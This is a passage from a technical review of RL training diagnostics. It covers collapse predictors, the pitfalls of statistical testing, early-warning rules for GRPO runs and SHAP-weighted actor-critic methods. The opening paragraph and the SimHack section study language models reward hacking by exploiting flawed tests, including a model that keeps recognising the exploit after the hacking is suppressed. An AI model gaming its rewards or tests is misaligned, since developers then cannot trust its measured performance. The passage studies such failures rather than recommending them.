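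Beigi and colleagues also repaired the tests partway through training, at about step 180. The hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the score from direct questions stayed at about 0.73. When they brought the flawed tests back 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The stable score indicated that the model could still recognise the exploit even while its behaviour looked safe.

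## A gradient-based predictor of collapse that its authors withdrew

Beigi and colleagues found signals that preceded reward hacking, but they didn't test them on new training runs. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) tested their own predictor on new runs, and the predictor failed. In an earlier version of the paper, released in July 2026, they presented a gradient-based score that closely followed the performance of a planning agent. In the October revision, they withdrew the claim that this score predicts performance.

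### Planning inside a learned model

In LunarLander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it softly between two flags. It observes eight numbers, including position, speed and angle. A return of 200 counts as solving the task. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained a world model, a neural network that predicts future observations and rewards, on 872 episodes played by people. The model summarises the situation in a latent state, a list of 272 internal numbers.

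A planner then uses the world model to choose actions. At each step it samples 384 sequences of 25 actions, has the model predict their rewards, and samples again near the best ones, for four rounds in total. It takes only the first action before planning again. The planner doesn't learn, so apart from chance, differences in return between checkpoints come from the world model.

In the original run, the model trained for 500 epochs. Smolyanskiy and Shock tested 100 checkpoints on 20 episodes each and smoothed the returns by averaging over seven neighbouring checkpoints. The smoothed return peaked at +153 near epoch 310. After epoch 380 it collapsed, reaching −55 at epoch 405. Validation loss, the model's prediction error on held-out data, kept improving throughout. It was lowest at epoch 470, when the planner's return was only +79.

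This setting differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the world model learned by supervised prediction from a fixed dataset. The collapse was in the return of an agent that relied on the model.

### The Reward Observability Fraction

The score, called the Reward Observability Fraction (ROF), is the share of the reward gradient that lies in directions where a change in the latent state would show up in later observations. The reward gradient lists how strongly the predicted reward responds to a small change in each latent number.

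Suppose the warehouse cart's latent state consists of distance, speed and charge, but its only sensor measures distance. One reading gives the distance, and a second makes it possible to work out the speed, because speed determines how much the distance changes between readings. If charge affects neither distance nor speed, no number of readings will reveal it. With a reward gradient of (2, −1, 0.5), ROF is (4 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.95.

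For a neural network, the calculation begins with a linear approximation around a given state. The matrix A describes how the latent state changes from one step to the next, and C describes how an observation depends on the latent state. Then

$$\mathcal{O}_H = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{H-1} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{ROF} = \frac{\lVert P g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

Each block of the first matrix shows how one of the next H observations depends on the current latent state. Together, the rows span the observable directions. The vector g is the reward gradient, and P projects it onto those directions. Smolyanskiy and Shock average the result over many states.

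ROF resembles gradient saliency because it uses the derivative of an output. It also resembles Beylier and colleagues' attention profiles, which report each object's share of attribution. But ROF applies to internal numbers rather than input features, and to the predicted reward rather than the planner's choice of action. It also can't show which features matter. If the cart's reward gradient changed from (2, −1, 0.5) to (1, −2, 0.5), the prediction would depend much more on speed and less on distance, but ROF would still be 0.95.

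### The original evidence

In the original run, checkpoints with lower ROF tended to have higher returns. The Spearman correlation across the 100 checkpoints was −0.71, the strongest of 40 metrics, with a reported p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. Validation loss had a correlation with return of only 0.09. A composite score built around ROF selected epoch 280, where the planner's return was +163.

Smolyanskiy and Shock also had a plausible mechanism. During training, real observations correct the observable part of the latent state, but the planner looks 25 steps ahead without that correction. A reward prediction that depends mostly on observable directions should therefore become less accurate as the planner looks further ahead.

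They supported this with a second task, Reacher, in which a robot arm reaches for a target. The current observation and action predict the reward almost perfectly in Reacher (R² = 0.9998, compared with 0.29 in LunarLander). They argued that ROF should matter only when the reward depends on information missing from the current observation, and its correlation with return in Reacher was indeed weak, at +0.14.

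The revised paper casts doubt on the mechanism. Smolyanskiy and Shock added errors to the latent state and then let the model process real observations. After ten steps, errors in observable directions were still 64–93% of their original size, while errors in unobservable directions had shrunk to 11–17%. Real observations did much less to correct errors in observable directions than the explanation assumed.

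The score was also too noisy to use at a single checkpoint. Scores recomputed with 64 sampled states instead of 128 correlated with the originals at only 0.50. The average difference between the two sets was 0.009, almost as large as the standard deviation within a run, 0.011. Averaging over three sets of samples and about 20 checkpoints removed most of the noise, but 20 checkpoints cover 100 epochs, and the collapse began only 70 epochs after the return peaked.

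### The score depends on the units

A more basic problem is that ROF can change when the model's predictions do not. If a latent state has two coordinates, the reward gradient is (1, 1), and observations reveal only the first coordinate, ROF is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50.

If we measure the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger, so a change of one unit has a tenth of the effect on the reward. The gradient becomes (1, 0.1), and ROF becomes 1/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99, although the model still predicts the same reward in every situation.

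The units of a latent state are arbitrary, because multiplying one latent number by ten and dividing every weight applied to it by ten doesn't change any prediction. A difference in ROF between two models may reflect only such a rescaling.

The revised paper corrects for this by whitening, which scales the gradient by how much the latent state varies in each direction. If the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, the gradient entries (1, 1) become 1 and 0.2, and the whitened ROF is 1/(1 + 0.04) ≈ 0.96. In the smaller units, the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1. Their product is still 0.2, so the score stays at 0.96.

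The correction changed most of the comparisons:

| Quantity | Raw ROF | Whitened ROF |
|---|---|---|
| Level in 22 LunarLander runs | 0.20 to 0.37 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Increase after halving the recurrent part of the latent state | 0.098 | 0.007 |
| Correlation with return within a run, 8 LunarLander runs | −0.55 to +0.32 | +0.03 to +0.77 |
| Correlation with return within a run, 8 Reacher runs | +0.26 to +0.87 | −0.73 to −0.40 |

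Halving the recurrent part of the latent state, which carries information from step to step, seemed to raise ROF substantially, but the effect almost disappeared after whitening. Across twelve runs, the rank correlation between raw and whitened ROF was −0.09, so a run's rank on one gave almost no information about its rank on the other.

The third row is the strongest evidence against the original claim. No run had a raw correlation as strong as −0.71, and some were positive. After whitening, all eight correlations were positive, the opposite of the original result. A shared trend that repeats in every run would also give the same sign each time, so this consistency does not show that whitened ROF predicts collapse. The Reacher correlations were just as consistent in the other direction.

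### A hundred checkpoints from one run

The p-value of 10⁻¹⁵ is not convincing because the 100 checkpoints are not independent observations. Each one continues the training of the one before. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest thing that can independently receive a treatment, from the observational unit, the thing a researcher measures. Here the run is the experimental unit and the checkpoint is the observational unit, so 100 checkpoints of one run give a sample size of one.

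Pseudoreplication, the mistake of treating dependent measurements as independent, is common. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

Smoothing strengthened the dependence. Neighbouring seven-checkpoint averages share six checkpoints, and 100 checkpoints yield only about 14 non-overlapping averages.

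Random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step, show how misleading such data can be. Xie and Zhu (2026) proved in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* that the Spearman correlation between two unrelated walks does not approach zero as the walks get longer. Its standard deviation levels off at about 0.47. For 100 independent pairs of observations, the standard deviation would be 1/√99 ≈ 0.10.

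A correlation of −0.71 is therefore about seven standard deviations from zero if the checkpoints are independent, but only 1.5 if the two curves behave like random walks. Training curves aren't exactly random walks, so the right figure probably lies between the two. The original paper called any correlation of at least 0.30 in size "strong", but two unrelated random walks often reach that threshold.

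Saving a checkpoint after every epoch instead of every fifth would not solve this, because it would only add measurements of the same run. Shuffling the checkpoints to see how often chance produces an equally strong relationship would not solve it either. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, proved that this test fails for distance correlation, a measure that also detects curved relationships. Shuffling destroys the time order that produced the false correlation, so the shuffled data show weaker correlations and the original looks significant by comparison. As the random walks get longer, the test becomes almost certain to report a relationship between them, even though they are independent.

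### The same configuration with different outcomes

The evidence had to come from additional runs rather than additional checkpoints. Five of eight runs with identical data and configuration collapsed. One seed led to collapse on one graphics card but not on another, although the seed fixes the random numbers used in training. This is probably because different cards round some calculations differently and these tiny differences grow over hundreds of epochs. Validation loss kept improving even in runs that collapsed.

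Smolyanskiy and Shock had also stopped the original run at epoch 300 and resumed it in a new process, which reset the optimiser's running averages and the random number sequence. The collapse came about 80 epochs later. Nobody could tell from that run alone whether the restart had contributed.

ROF failed to separate the collapsed runs from the others. The configurations were identical, so a signal couldn't have separated them just by detecting a difference in the settings.

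### Permutation tests and 108 candidates

Smolyanskiy and Shock then looked for any other signal that might work. They took 27 metrics that they had recorded in every run, including prediction errors, ROF and measures of the model's sensitivity to its inputs. They smoothed each metric over training and reduced it to four numbers per run:

- its average
- its last value
- its overall change from first to last
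- its largest fall from an earlier peak

This gave 108 candidate predictors, each with one value per run, which avoids counting checkpoints as independent evidence. The summaries covered training to the end, so they could include measurements made after a collapse had started, which makes the task easier than giving an early warning.

A permutation test checks whether a candidate predictor separates runs that collapsed from runs that did not better than chance would. It shuffles the "collapsed" and "did not collapse" labels among the runs and keeps each run's measurements intact. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one, as *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* explains. The ANOSIM test that Beylier and colleagues used on attention profiles was also a permutation test, but it shuffled algorithm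 labels.

If three of eight runs did not collapse, and a candidate gives those three the lowest, second-lowest and fourth-lowest values, their ranks sum to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. There are 56 ways to assign the label "did not collapse" to three of the eight runs. Two of them give a sum of 7 or less, and two more are equally extreme at the other end, with sums of 20 and 21, so the p-value is 4/56 ≈ 0.07. Even if the candidate separated the two groups perfectly, the p-value would be 2/56 ≈ 0.04.

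Testing many candidates makes a low p-value weaker evidence. A useless metric has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, so if 108 useless metrics were each tested at that level, an average of 108 × 0.05 = 5.4 would pass. This average holds even if the metrics are correlated. If they were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁸, or more than 99%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each candidate would need a p-value below 0.05/108 ≈ 0.0005. Eight runs cannot produce a p-value that small. That would take at least 15 runs, seven of one kind and eight of the other, and the candidate would have to separate the two kinds perfectly.

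An alternative is to compare each candidate with the best result from each shuffle:

$$\tilde{p}_i = \Pr\left(\max_{1 \le l \le m} |T_l| \ge |t_i|\right)$$

Here t_i is the real statistic for candidate i, T_l is the statistic for candidate l after a shuffle, and m is the number of candidates. According to *PERMUTOOLS*, a paper on a statistical software package, this method misses fewer real effects than conventional corrections such as Bonferroni's. It helps most when candidates overlap. The candidates here overlap because each metric has four summaries and several metrics measure similar errors.

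Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 candidates, and none passed the permutation test. The best candidate also failed when they tested it on new runs. This second test matters because the best of many candidates usually looks better than it is, and the new runs played no part in choosing it.

Collapse may still be predictable. With eight runs split five to three, about four of 108 useless candidates would separate the two groups perfectly by chance, so a real predictor wouldn't stand out. Smolyanskiy and Shock leave open whether anyone can predict collapse from the model and its recorded data alone.

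### What carries over to input attributions

Smolyanskiy and Shock did not test input attributions, so their negative result doesn't rule out attribution drift as a predictor. Some of their 108 summaries measured change over training, but only in overall scores such as ROF. As the cart example showed, such a score can stay constant while the features behind a prediction change.

Units are also less of a problem for inputs. The environment fixes the units of the cart's speed and the network can't change them, so an engineer can compare the gradient with respect to speed at two checkpoints. Comparing the gradients for speed and distance still depends on the units of both. Gradient-times-input avoids this because multiplying a feature by ten divides its gradient by ten, which leaves the product unchanged.

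Multiple testing is the same problem for any signal, and attribution drift has many possible versions. Six attribution methods, six probe sets and three ways of summarising drift would already give 108 candidates.

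## Early-warning rules built on ordinary training statistics

Measuring attribution drift takes extra computation at every checkpoint, so it is only worth doing if it predicts failure better than the statistics that training software already logs. Developers who train language models with GRPO usually watch the policy's entropy, the spread of rewards within a group, the KL divergence from the starting model, and the gradient norm, all of which take almost no extra computation to record.

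### Why these statistics may move first

GRPO converts the rewards in a group of attempts into advantages, which determine how strongly training reinforces each attempt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

Here R_i is the reward of attempt i, R̄ and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Entropy can fall while the reward is still rising, because at first the policy is dropping choices that don't work. If it drops too many, it stops producing the alternatives it would need in order to recover. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) instead describes agents whose entropy climbed after their reward had levelled off. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the reward of one small Llama model dropped abruptly after the entropy spike, and an alarm for low entropy would have missed it.

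Reward spread is σ_R. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For pass-or-fail rewards, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance in a group of g attempts with success rate p:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_R^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

With a binary reward, a success rate of 2% and groups of eight attempts, the expected reward variance within a group is about 0.017, and all eight attempts fail in 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of groups. Learning has then nearly stopped, although the average reward may not have fallen yet. But a variance near zero can also occur when the model solves every problem.

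Reward variance and entropy seem to carry largely separate information. *RAGEN-2* (2026) found a Spearman correlation of −0.14 between them, compared with 0.63 between reward variance and task reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, part of the second correlation would follow from arithmetic, because the variance, p(1 − p), rises with the pass rate p until p reaches one half.

KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π₀, usually the starting model:

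$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

KL divergence from the reference model grows when the model favours outputs that the reference considered unlikely, which can happen before the reward shows any problem. A low value does not rule out a collapse. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a collapsed run in which KL reached 0.74 and then fell to 0.055 as a fixed penalty pulled the model back towards its reference. That was lower than the final value in any of the four earlier, stable stages of training.

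The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient, and a spike means that training is pushing the model towards a sudden change. The spike may come too late to be a useful warning. *RAGEN* (2025) reports that entropy and reward spread often became erratic before the reward fell, while gradient spikes marked a collapse that was already hard to reverse. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that gradient alignment, a measure of whether gradients point the same way, also gave little warning near the edge of stability, staying close to normal until about the time of the collapse. The norm can also shrink, as it did in the run where KL fell to 0.055. It went from about 0.15 to 0.003 because the attempts in each group had become almost identical.

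### A rule fixed on four collapsed runs

The most careful test of a warning rule comes from Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Success earned 10 points and failure earned none. To speed up learning, Wang added a small reward for becoming better at predicting the next observation:

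$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

where Φ_t scores the prediction at step t from 0 to 1. These rewards can add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, which looks harmless next to 10 points for success.

Dividing by σ_R removes that protection. Suppose four attempts all fail the task, and their prediction rewards total 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. The standard deviation is about 0.022, so the advantages are −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If λ were ten times smaller, the rewards and their standard deviation would both shrink tenfold, leaving the advantages unchanged. Wang's software pools individual steps instead of whole attempts, but λ cancels in the same way. So when every attempt fails, the model trains at full strength on being predictable.

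On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting perfectly and completing no tasks. In a replay, a collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, so an engineer who monitored only invalid actions would have concluded that the agent was improving.

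Wang's rule raises an alarm once a run has met all three of these conditions, which need not begin at the same time:

- entropy has declined
- prediction accuracy is at least 0.95
- episode length is at least 95% of the maximum, or 47.5 steps

Of the four ordinary statistics, the rule uses only entropy, which would have raised too many alarms on its own. Entropy fell to 0.095 in one healthy run that was winning, and to 0.04 in another just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. The rule's other conditions filter out such cases, but one of them, prediction accuracy, could be measured only because Wang asked the agents for predictions. The rule would need a substitute for it in most other settings.

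Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then applied the rule once, on a fixed date, to 14 others. Three of these had collapsed, and the rule gave 73, 53 and 13 steps of warning. It also raised an alarm in one of the 11 healthy runs.

### What the lead times measure

Wang tested each agent on 32 games every five training steps. The collapse point is the first test in a lasting period with a success rate of at most 6.5%, or two games out of 32. By then the agent has lost almost everything it learned. The decline starts earlier, and in the three runs at different model sizes, the success rate took roughly 10 to 40 steps to fall to zero. The 13-step warning may therefore have come after the success rate had begun to fall, when an ordinary plot of performance would also have shown the problem. Wang does not compare the rule with a simple alarm triggered by a falling success rate.

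The start of the decline is also the more useful deadline, because nothing Wang tried after a collapse restored performance, including 50 steps of training without the division by σ_R. Phasing out the prediction reward while the agent was still improving prevented the collapse, and that run finished with a success rate of 40.1%. Wang reports that the combination of signals preceded the decline by 15 to 30 steps, which is probably closer to the time an engineer would have to act. No run tested whether acting on the alarm would prevent a collapse.

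### How much three collapses can establish

The rule seems to predict collapse better than chance. In a permutation test, four alarms assigned at random among the 14 runs caught all three collapses only about 1% of the time.

Its detection rate is much less certain. The exact 95% confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) contains every rate at which the observed count, or a more extreme one, has a probability of at least 2.5% in each direction. For three detections out of three, the lower limit solves

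$$p^3 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.29$$

so the data are compatible with a rule that misses most collapses. For one false alarm in 11 healthy runs, the interval goes from 0.2% to 41%. Even a perfect record would need about 35 collapses before the lower limit reached 90%.

Wang states several caveats that add to the uncertainty. Two of the healthy runs had helped motivate the rule, which leaves nine independent ones and raises the upper limit for false alarms to 48%. Wang also mistakenly omitted one run that had not collapsed, although the rule would not have flagged it. Five collapses that came after the test date were never scored. "Healthy" meant only that a run had no lasting period near zero, so the group includes some that trained poorly. The run with the false alarm was one of these borderline cases, scoring 38.6% in a larger evaluation, below all three baseline runs.

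Two other collapses occurred in 8-billion-parameter models that learned prediction through a separate loss instead of a reward, and episodes in these runs did not stretch to the maximum length. Wang reasonably doesn't count these collapses as misses, because the rule was built for a different kind of failure. But an engineer doesn't know in advance which kind will occur, and counting the two as misses gives three detections out of five, with an interval from 15% to 95%.

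The test runs also resembled the ones used to set the thresholds. One differed mainly in using λ = 0.01 instead of 0.1, which by Wang's algebra should hardly change the updates. The other two changed the group size. For comparison, Smolyanskiy and Shock used 19 runs to finalize a detector based on their gradient score. On later runs, it caught two collapses, missed six and gave one false alarm.

### How often a warning would be right

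Even with known error rates, the value of a warning depends on how common collapse is. Suppose 5% of runs collapse, and a rule detects 90% of collapses and gives false alarms in 9% of healthy runs, about the rate in Wang's test. Among 1,000 runs, 50 collapse and the rule flags 45 of them. It also flags about 86 of the 950 healthy runs, so only 45 of about 131 warnings, or 34%, are correct.

The table shows this percentage for other collapse and false alarm rates, with detection kept at 90%:

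| Runs that collapse | 1% false alarms | 9% false alarms | 41% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 34% | 10% |
| 20% | 96% | 71% | 35% |
| 60% | 99% | 94% | 77% |

In Wang's test, three of four warnings were right, but 21% of the runs collapsed because the study deliberately included failure-prone settings. Collapses may be much rarer in routine training. In *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026), which covers deep-learning programs in general, 4.4% of runs were unstable, and 96% of those failed in the first epoch, too early for a warning based on trends over training.

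A rule whose warnings are right a third of the time can still be useful if the response takes little effort, such as saving a checkpoint and reading some transcripts. Stopping the run at each warning would waste a lot of training time, since Wang's runs took 18 to 24 hours each and the rule in the example would interrupt almost two healthy runs for every collapse it caught.

### The claim of 30 to 100 steps

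Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, claims more broadly that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The book draws on Verma's own runs on one or a few GPUs. Verma recommends watching the four statistics above and the rate of badly formatted outputs. Suggested limits include a maximum KL of around 0.5 and an entropy floor of 0.10, with action after about ten steps below that floor.

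The chapter with this claim gives no number of runs and no false alarm rate. Verma's catalogue of failures shows that the claimed range of warning times can't apply to all of them. Entropy collapse typically develops between steps 20 and 50, which rules out 100 steps of warning, and one wrong clipping setting ruins a run on its first step. More importantly, it's impossible to tell from failed runs how often entropy falls in successful ones. Two winning agents in Wang's study went below Verma's floor, reaching 0.095 and 0.04. Wang doesn't report whether they stayed there for ten steps, but stopping the agent that reached 0.04 would have ended its run just before its biggest improvement. Verma presents the limits as starting points and advises readers to measure their own.

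### Disturbing training on purpose

Researchers can also cause instability deliberately to get more failures to study. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated control tasks, as well as GPT-2 language models, and disturbed training 20–40% of the way through. For example, they briefly raised the learning rate, added noise to the weights or distorted the reward. On a task with a running robot, agents trained with three algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, earned similar returns before the disturbance. A single learning-rate spike then permanently ruined the PPO agent, while the SAC and TD3 agents recovered.

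One early-warning method trains a recurrent network on logs from undisturbed runs. The network compresses gradients, losses and optimiser statistics into a few numbers, and a large departure from their normal values suggests trouble. In runs that collapsed, these departures came before performance fell.

Zhang and colleagues are clear that they established this order in retrospect and do not claim to predict collapse. Their design would make prediction hard to show anyway. The disturbance itself changes the gradients and losses, so the network may be detecting the disturbance and not a developing collapse. To separate the two, one would compare runs that received the same disturbance, some of which recovered. The reported averages instead compare different disturbances:

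| Disturbance | Departure from normal | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate spike | 3.22 | No delay |
| Weight noise | 3.60 | No delay |
| Gradient flip | 8.35 | 113 |

The largest departure followed the disturbance with the slowest recovery. This would be expected if the signal were useful, but also if flipping gradients were simply a more severe disturbance. The 113 steps are also puzzling because Zhang and colleagues define a collapse as a failure to recover, which makes it unclear whether these runs collapsed.

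### Forecasts of reward hacking before training

*SimHack* forecasts the step at which at least half of a model's attempts will exploit a flaw in the reward. It bases the forecast on earlier runs on the same pool of programming problems and does not monitor the run itself. The dataset has 325 runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

For each problem, the simulator keeps the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws simulated attempts from these probabilities and updates them:

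$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

S_t holds the probabilities at step t, and B_t holds the simulated attempts. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The simulator learns α and β from the earlier runs.

The main test used ten runs with the smaller model to forecast when hacking would start in eight new training setups for the larger one. The median relative error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between forecast and actual onset was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each setup were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. That comparison is biased against the real runs because the five used for the estimate and the five used to check it came from the same set of ten, so if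 one half happened to start hacking late, the other half tended to start early.

The better evidence is that the forecasts helped the researchers choose new orderings of the training problems. They designed several, used the simulator to pick four, and trained real models on them. Hacking started 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Presenting easy problems first, a common choice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives.

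These forecasts predict when hacking will become dominant in an environment with a known flaw, but they can't be used to tell whether an unfamiliar environment has one. They also don't account for anything unusual in the current run. A low initial hacking rate doesn't mean widespread hacking will come later, since some models that rarely hacked at first reached that point sooner than models that began with higher rates.

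### Attribution drift against these signals

Before GRPO, researchers studying deep Q-learning looked for signs of trouble inside the network by measuring the rank of its representation (how many independent directions its internal features use), the share of inactive neurons, and policy churn (the share of states in which an update changes the preferred action). Churn is considerable even in typical Atari runs, so it is not a warning in itself. Later work tried to reduce it instead of using it as a warning.

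No study appears to have compared attribution drift with entropy, reward spread, KL divergence or gradient norm on the same runs. Dhayalkar comes closest, but he compared drift with accuracy in text classifiers, which have no policy that could collapse.

Attribution drift may be low after a collapse. Once the gradient norm has fallen to 0.003, the weights barely change from one step to the next, so attributions on a fixed probe set should barely change either. A monitor that scores stable attributions as healthy would rate a run that had stopped learning highest. Any useful warning would have to come from the period before the collapse.

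Wang's runs suggest a good test for that period. Entropy fell both in the agents that collapsed and in some that were about to improve, and Wang needed task-specific measurements to tell them apart. Attribution drift on a fixed probe set would add information that the ordinary statistics lack if it could separate those two groups without such measurements. If it only fell whenever entropy fell, computing it would be redundant.

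## Reinforcement learning that uses attributions to guide training

Monitoring can reveal only correlations, because it records attributions without changing the training. Some reinforcement learning methods use attributions to change what the agent learns, so comparing agents trained with and without one of these methods is an experiment. The comparison can show that the method works, but finding out why takes further comparisons, because each method changes several things at once.

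### Shapley values inside the actor

In *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) added Shapley values to an actor-critic algorithm, in which a critic estimates the return from each state and an actor learns to favour actions that do better than that estimate.

The actor stores a set of earlier states, each with a coefficient c_j. Its average action in a new state s depends on how similar s is to each stored state s_j. Leaving out a constant matrix, the formulas are

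$$h(s) = \sum_j \kappa(s,s_j)\,c_j, \qquad \kappa(s,s_j) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\,(s_i - s_{j,i})^2\right), \qquad w_i = \max(\phi_i, \varepsilon_0)$$

Here φ_i is the importance of feature i for the critic's value estimate, based on its Shapley value, and ε₀ is a small minimum weight. If a feature has a large weight, states that differ in it count as dissimilar, so the actor can learn a different action for each. The feature's value barely affects the actor's action if the weight is close to zero.

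Suppose two states of the warehouse cart differ by 1 in distance and by 2 in speed. With a weight of 2 on distance and 1 on speed, their similarity is exp(−3) ≈ 0.05, and the actor treats them as almost unrelated. If the weight on speed falls to 0.01, the similarity rises to exp(−1.02) ≈ 0.36, and much of what the actor learns at one speed carries over to the other.

The critic doesn't use these weights, because its value estimates would then depend on their own attributions. It also learns on a faster schedule than the actor, which keeps the attributions fairly steady while the actor uses them. (The main text gives this step-size condition the wrong way round, but the appendix has it right.)

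One weakness of the design is that the attributions explain a value estimate, while the weights influence which action the agent chooses. Battery charge, for instance, could get a large weight without affecting the cart's choice. In the Tic-Tac-Toe example of Beechey and colleagues, every square would get the minimum weight, including the one the agent must block. Shapley values can also be negative, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they convert negative values into non-negative importances. If they apply the formula without converting them, a feature that strongly lowers the value estimate counts as unimportant.

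### What the convergence bound assumes

The main theorem limits the expected gap between the return J of the best policy π* and that of the policy π̃ at a randomly chosen training step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde{\pi})\right] \le \frac{\zeta}{1-\gamma} + C\,B(\varepsilon) + O\left(\frac{\log^2 T}{T^{1/4}(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

The first term comes from the error ζ that arises because the kernel can't represent the advantages exactly, and more training doesn't reduce it. B(ε) grows with the size ε of the errors in the observed state and is zero when there are none. The last term shrinks slowly as the number of training steps T increases. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this term takes 16 times as many steps.

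The proof assumes smooth, bounded kernels and stored states that are far enough apart. The distribution of visited states must change smoothly with the policy, and the agent must sample it reasonably quickly. The observation error must be a fixed function of the state and no larger than ε, whereas the experiments add random noise. The proof also relies on a condition on how sensitive the action probabilities are to the policy's parameters. Li and colleagues present this condition as a proposition, but their proof of it is circular.

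Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem only bounds the harm that attributions can do and doesn't show that they help. Errors in the state change the Shapley values, which change the kernel, and this adds a term to the bound that would be zero with fixed weights. The theorem also concerns robustness to input errors, not attribution stability.

### Results on three control tasks

Li and colleagues used ten random seeds on each of three simulated tasks. In Pendulum, which has three state features, the agent swings a pole upright. BipedalWalker is a two-legged robot, and Ant is a four-legged one with 105 features. One of the two SHAP versions fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, and the other conditions on them. The comparison methods, SAC (soft actor-critic) and PPO, use neural networks.

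| Agent | Pendulum | BipedalWalker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP weights, independent | −140 ± 26 | 279 ± 7 | 962 ± 7 |
| SHAP weights, conditional | −142 ± 27 | 276 ± 13 | 971 ± 15 |
| Uniform SHAP weights | −693 ± 335 | 265 ± 30 | 957 ± 10 |
| No SHAP weights | −719 ± 69 | 264 ± 17 | 954 ± 14 |
| Older kernel actor-critic | −900 ± 285 | 225 ± 48 | 965 ± 16 |
| SAC | −161 ± 41 | 314 ± 2 | 3,764 ± 972 |
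| PPO | −205 ± 85 | 202 ± 34 | 677 ± 73 |

The SHAP weights made a large difference on Pendulum and a small one on BipedalWalker. They had no clear effect on Ant, where the older method scored between the two SHAP versions. Li and colleagues suspect that the kernel limits performance on Ant.

They also conclude that the attributions make agents more robust to noise. This seems right on Pendulum, where noise with a variance of 0.01 lowered scores by about 13 points for the SHAP agents and 69 for the agents with uniform weights. But on BipedalWalker the SHAP agents lost about 6 points and the agents with uniform weights less than 1. On Ant the two SHAP versions lost 7 and 20 points, compared with 6 for the older method. The robustness on these two larger tasks therefore can't come mainly from the learned attributions. At a variance of 0.5, both SHAP versions failed on all three tasks.

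In the BipedalWalker runs, Li and colleagues read their heatmaps as showing that attributions in the independent version stayed almost fixed late in training, while several in the conditional version kept growing. The two versions had nearly the same returns, so this comparison, made by eye, gives no sign that the agent with steadier attributions performed better.

### Explaining the gain on Pendulum

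Extra computation is an unlikely explanation. On BipedalWalker, the independent version needed only 10% more arithmetic per iteration than the agent without SHAP weights. The conditional version needed four times as much but did no better than the independent one.

The features' different ranges are a more serious alternative explanation. On Pendulum, the sine and cosine of the angle lie between −1 and 1, but the angular velocity lies between −8 and 8. If every weight is 1, a hanging pole and an upright one have a similarity of exp(−2) ≈ 0.14, while two poles at the same angle whose velocities differ by 4 have a similarity of exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003. A moderate difference in velocity would therefore reduce similarity far more than the difference between up and down. By the end of training, the SHAP weights ranked velocity last, which would correct this. Rescaling the features to similar ranges,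 a routine step that Li and colleagues don't mention, might have done the same without any attributions.

They could test this by rescaling the features and keeping the weights equal. Another useful control would be to assign the learned weights to the wrong features, for instance by always swapping those for cosine and velocity. This would keep the amount of computation and the spread of the weights the same, so a drop in return would show that it matters which feature gets which weight.

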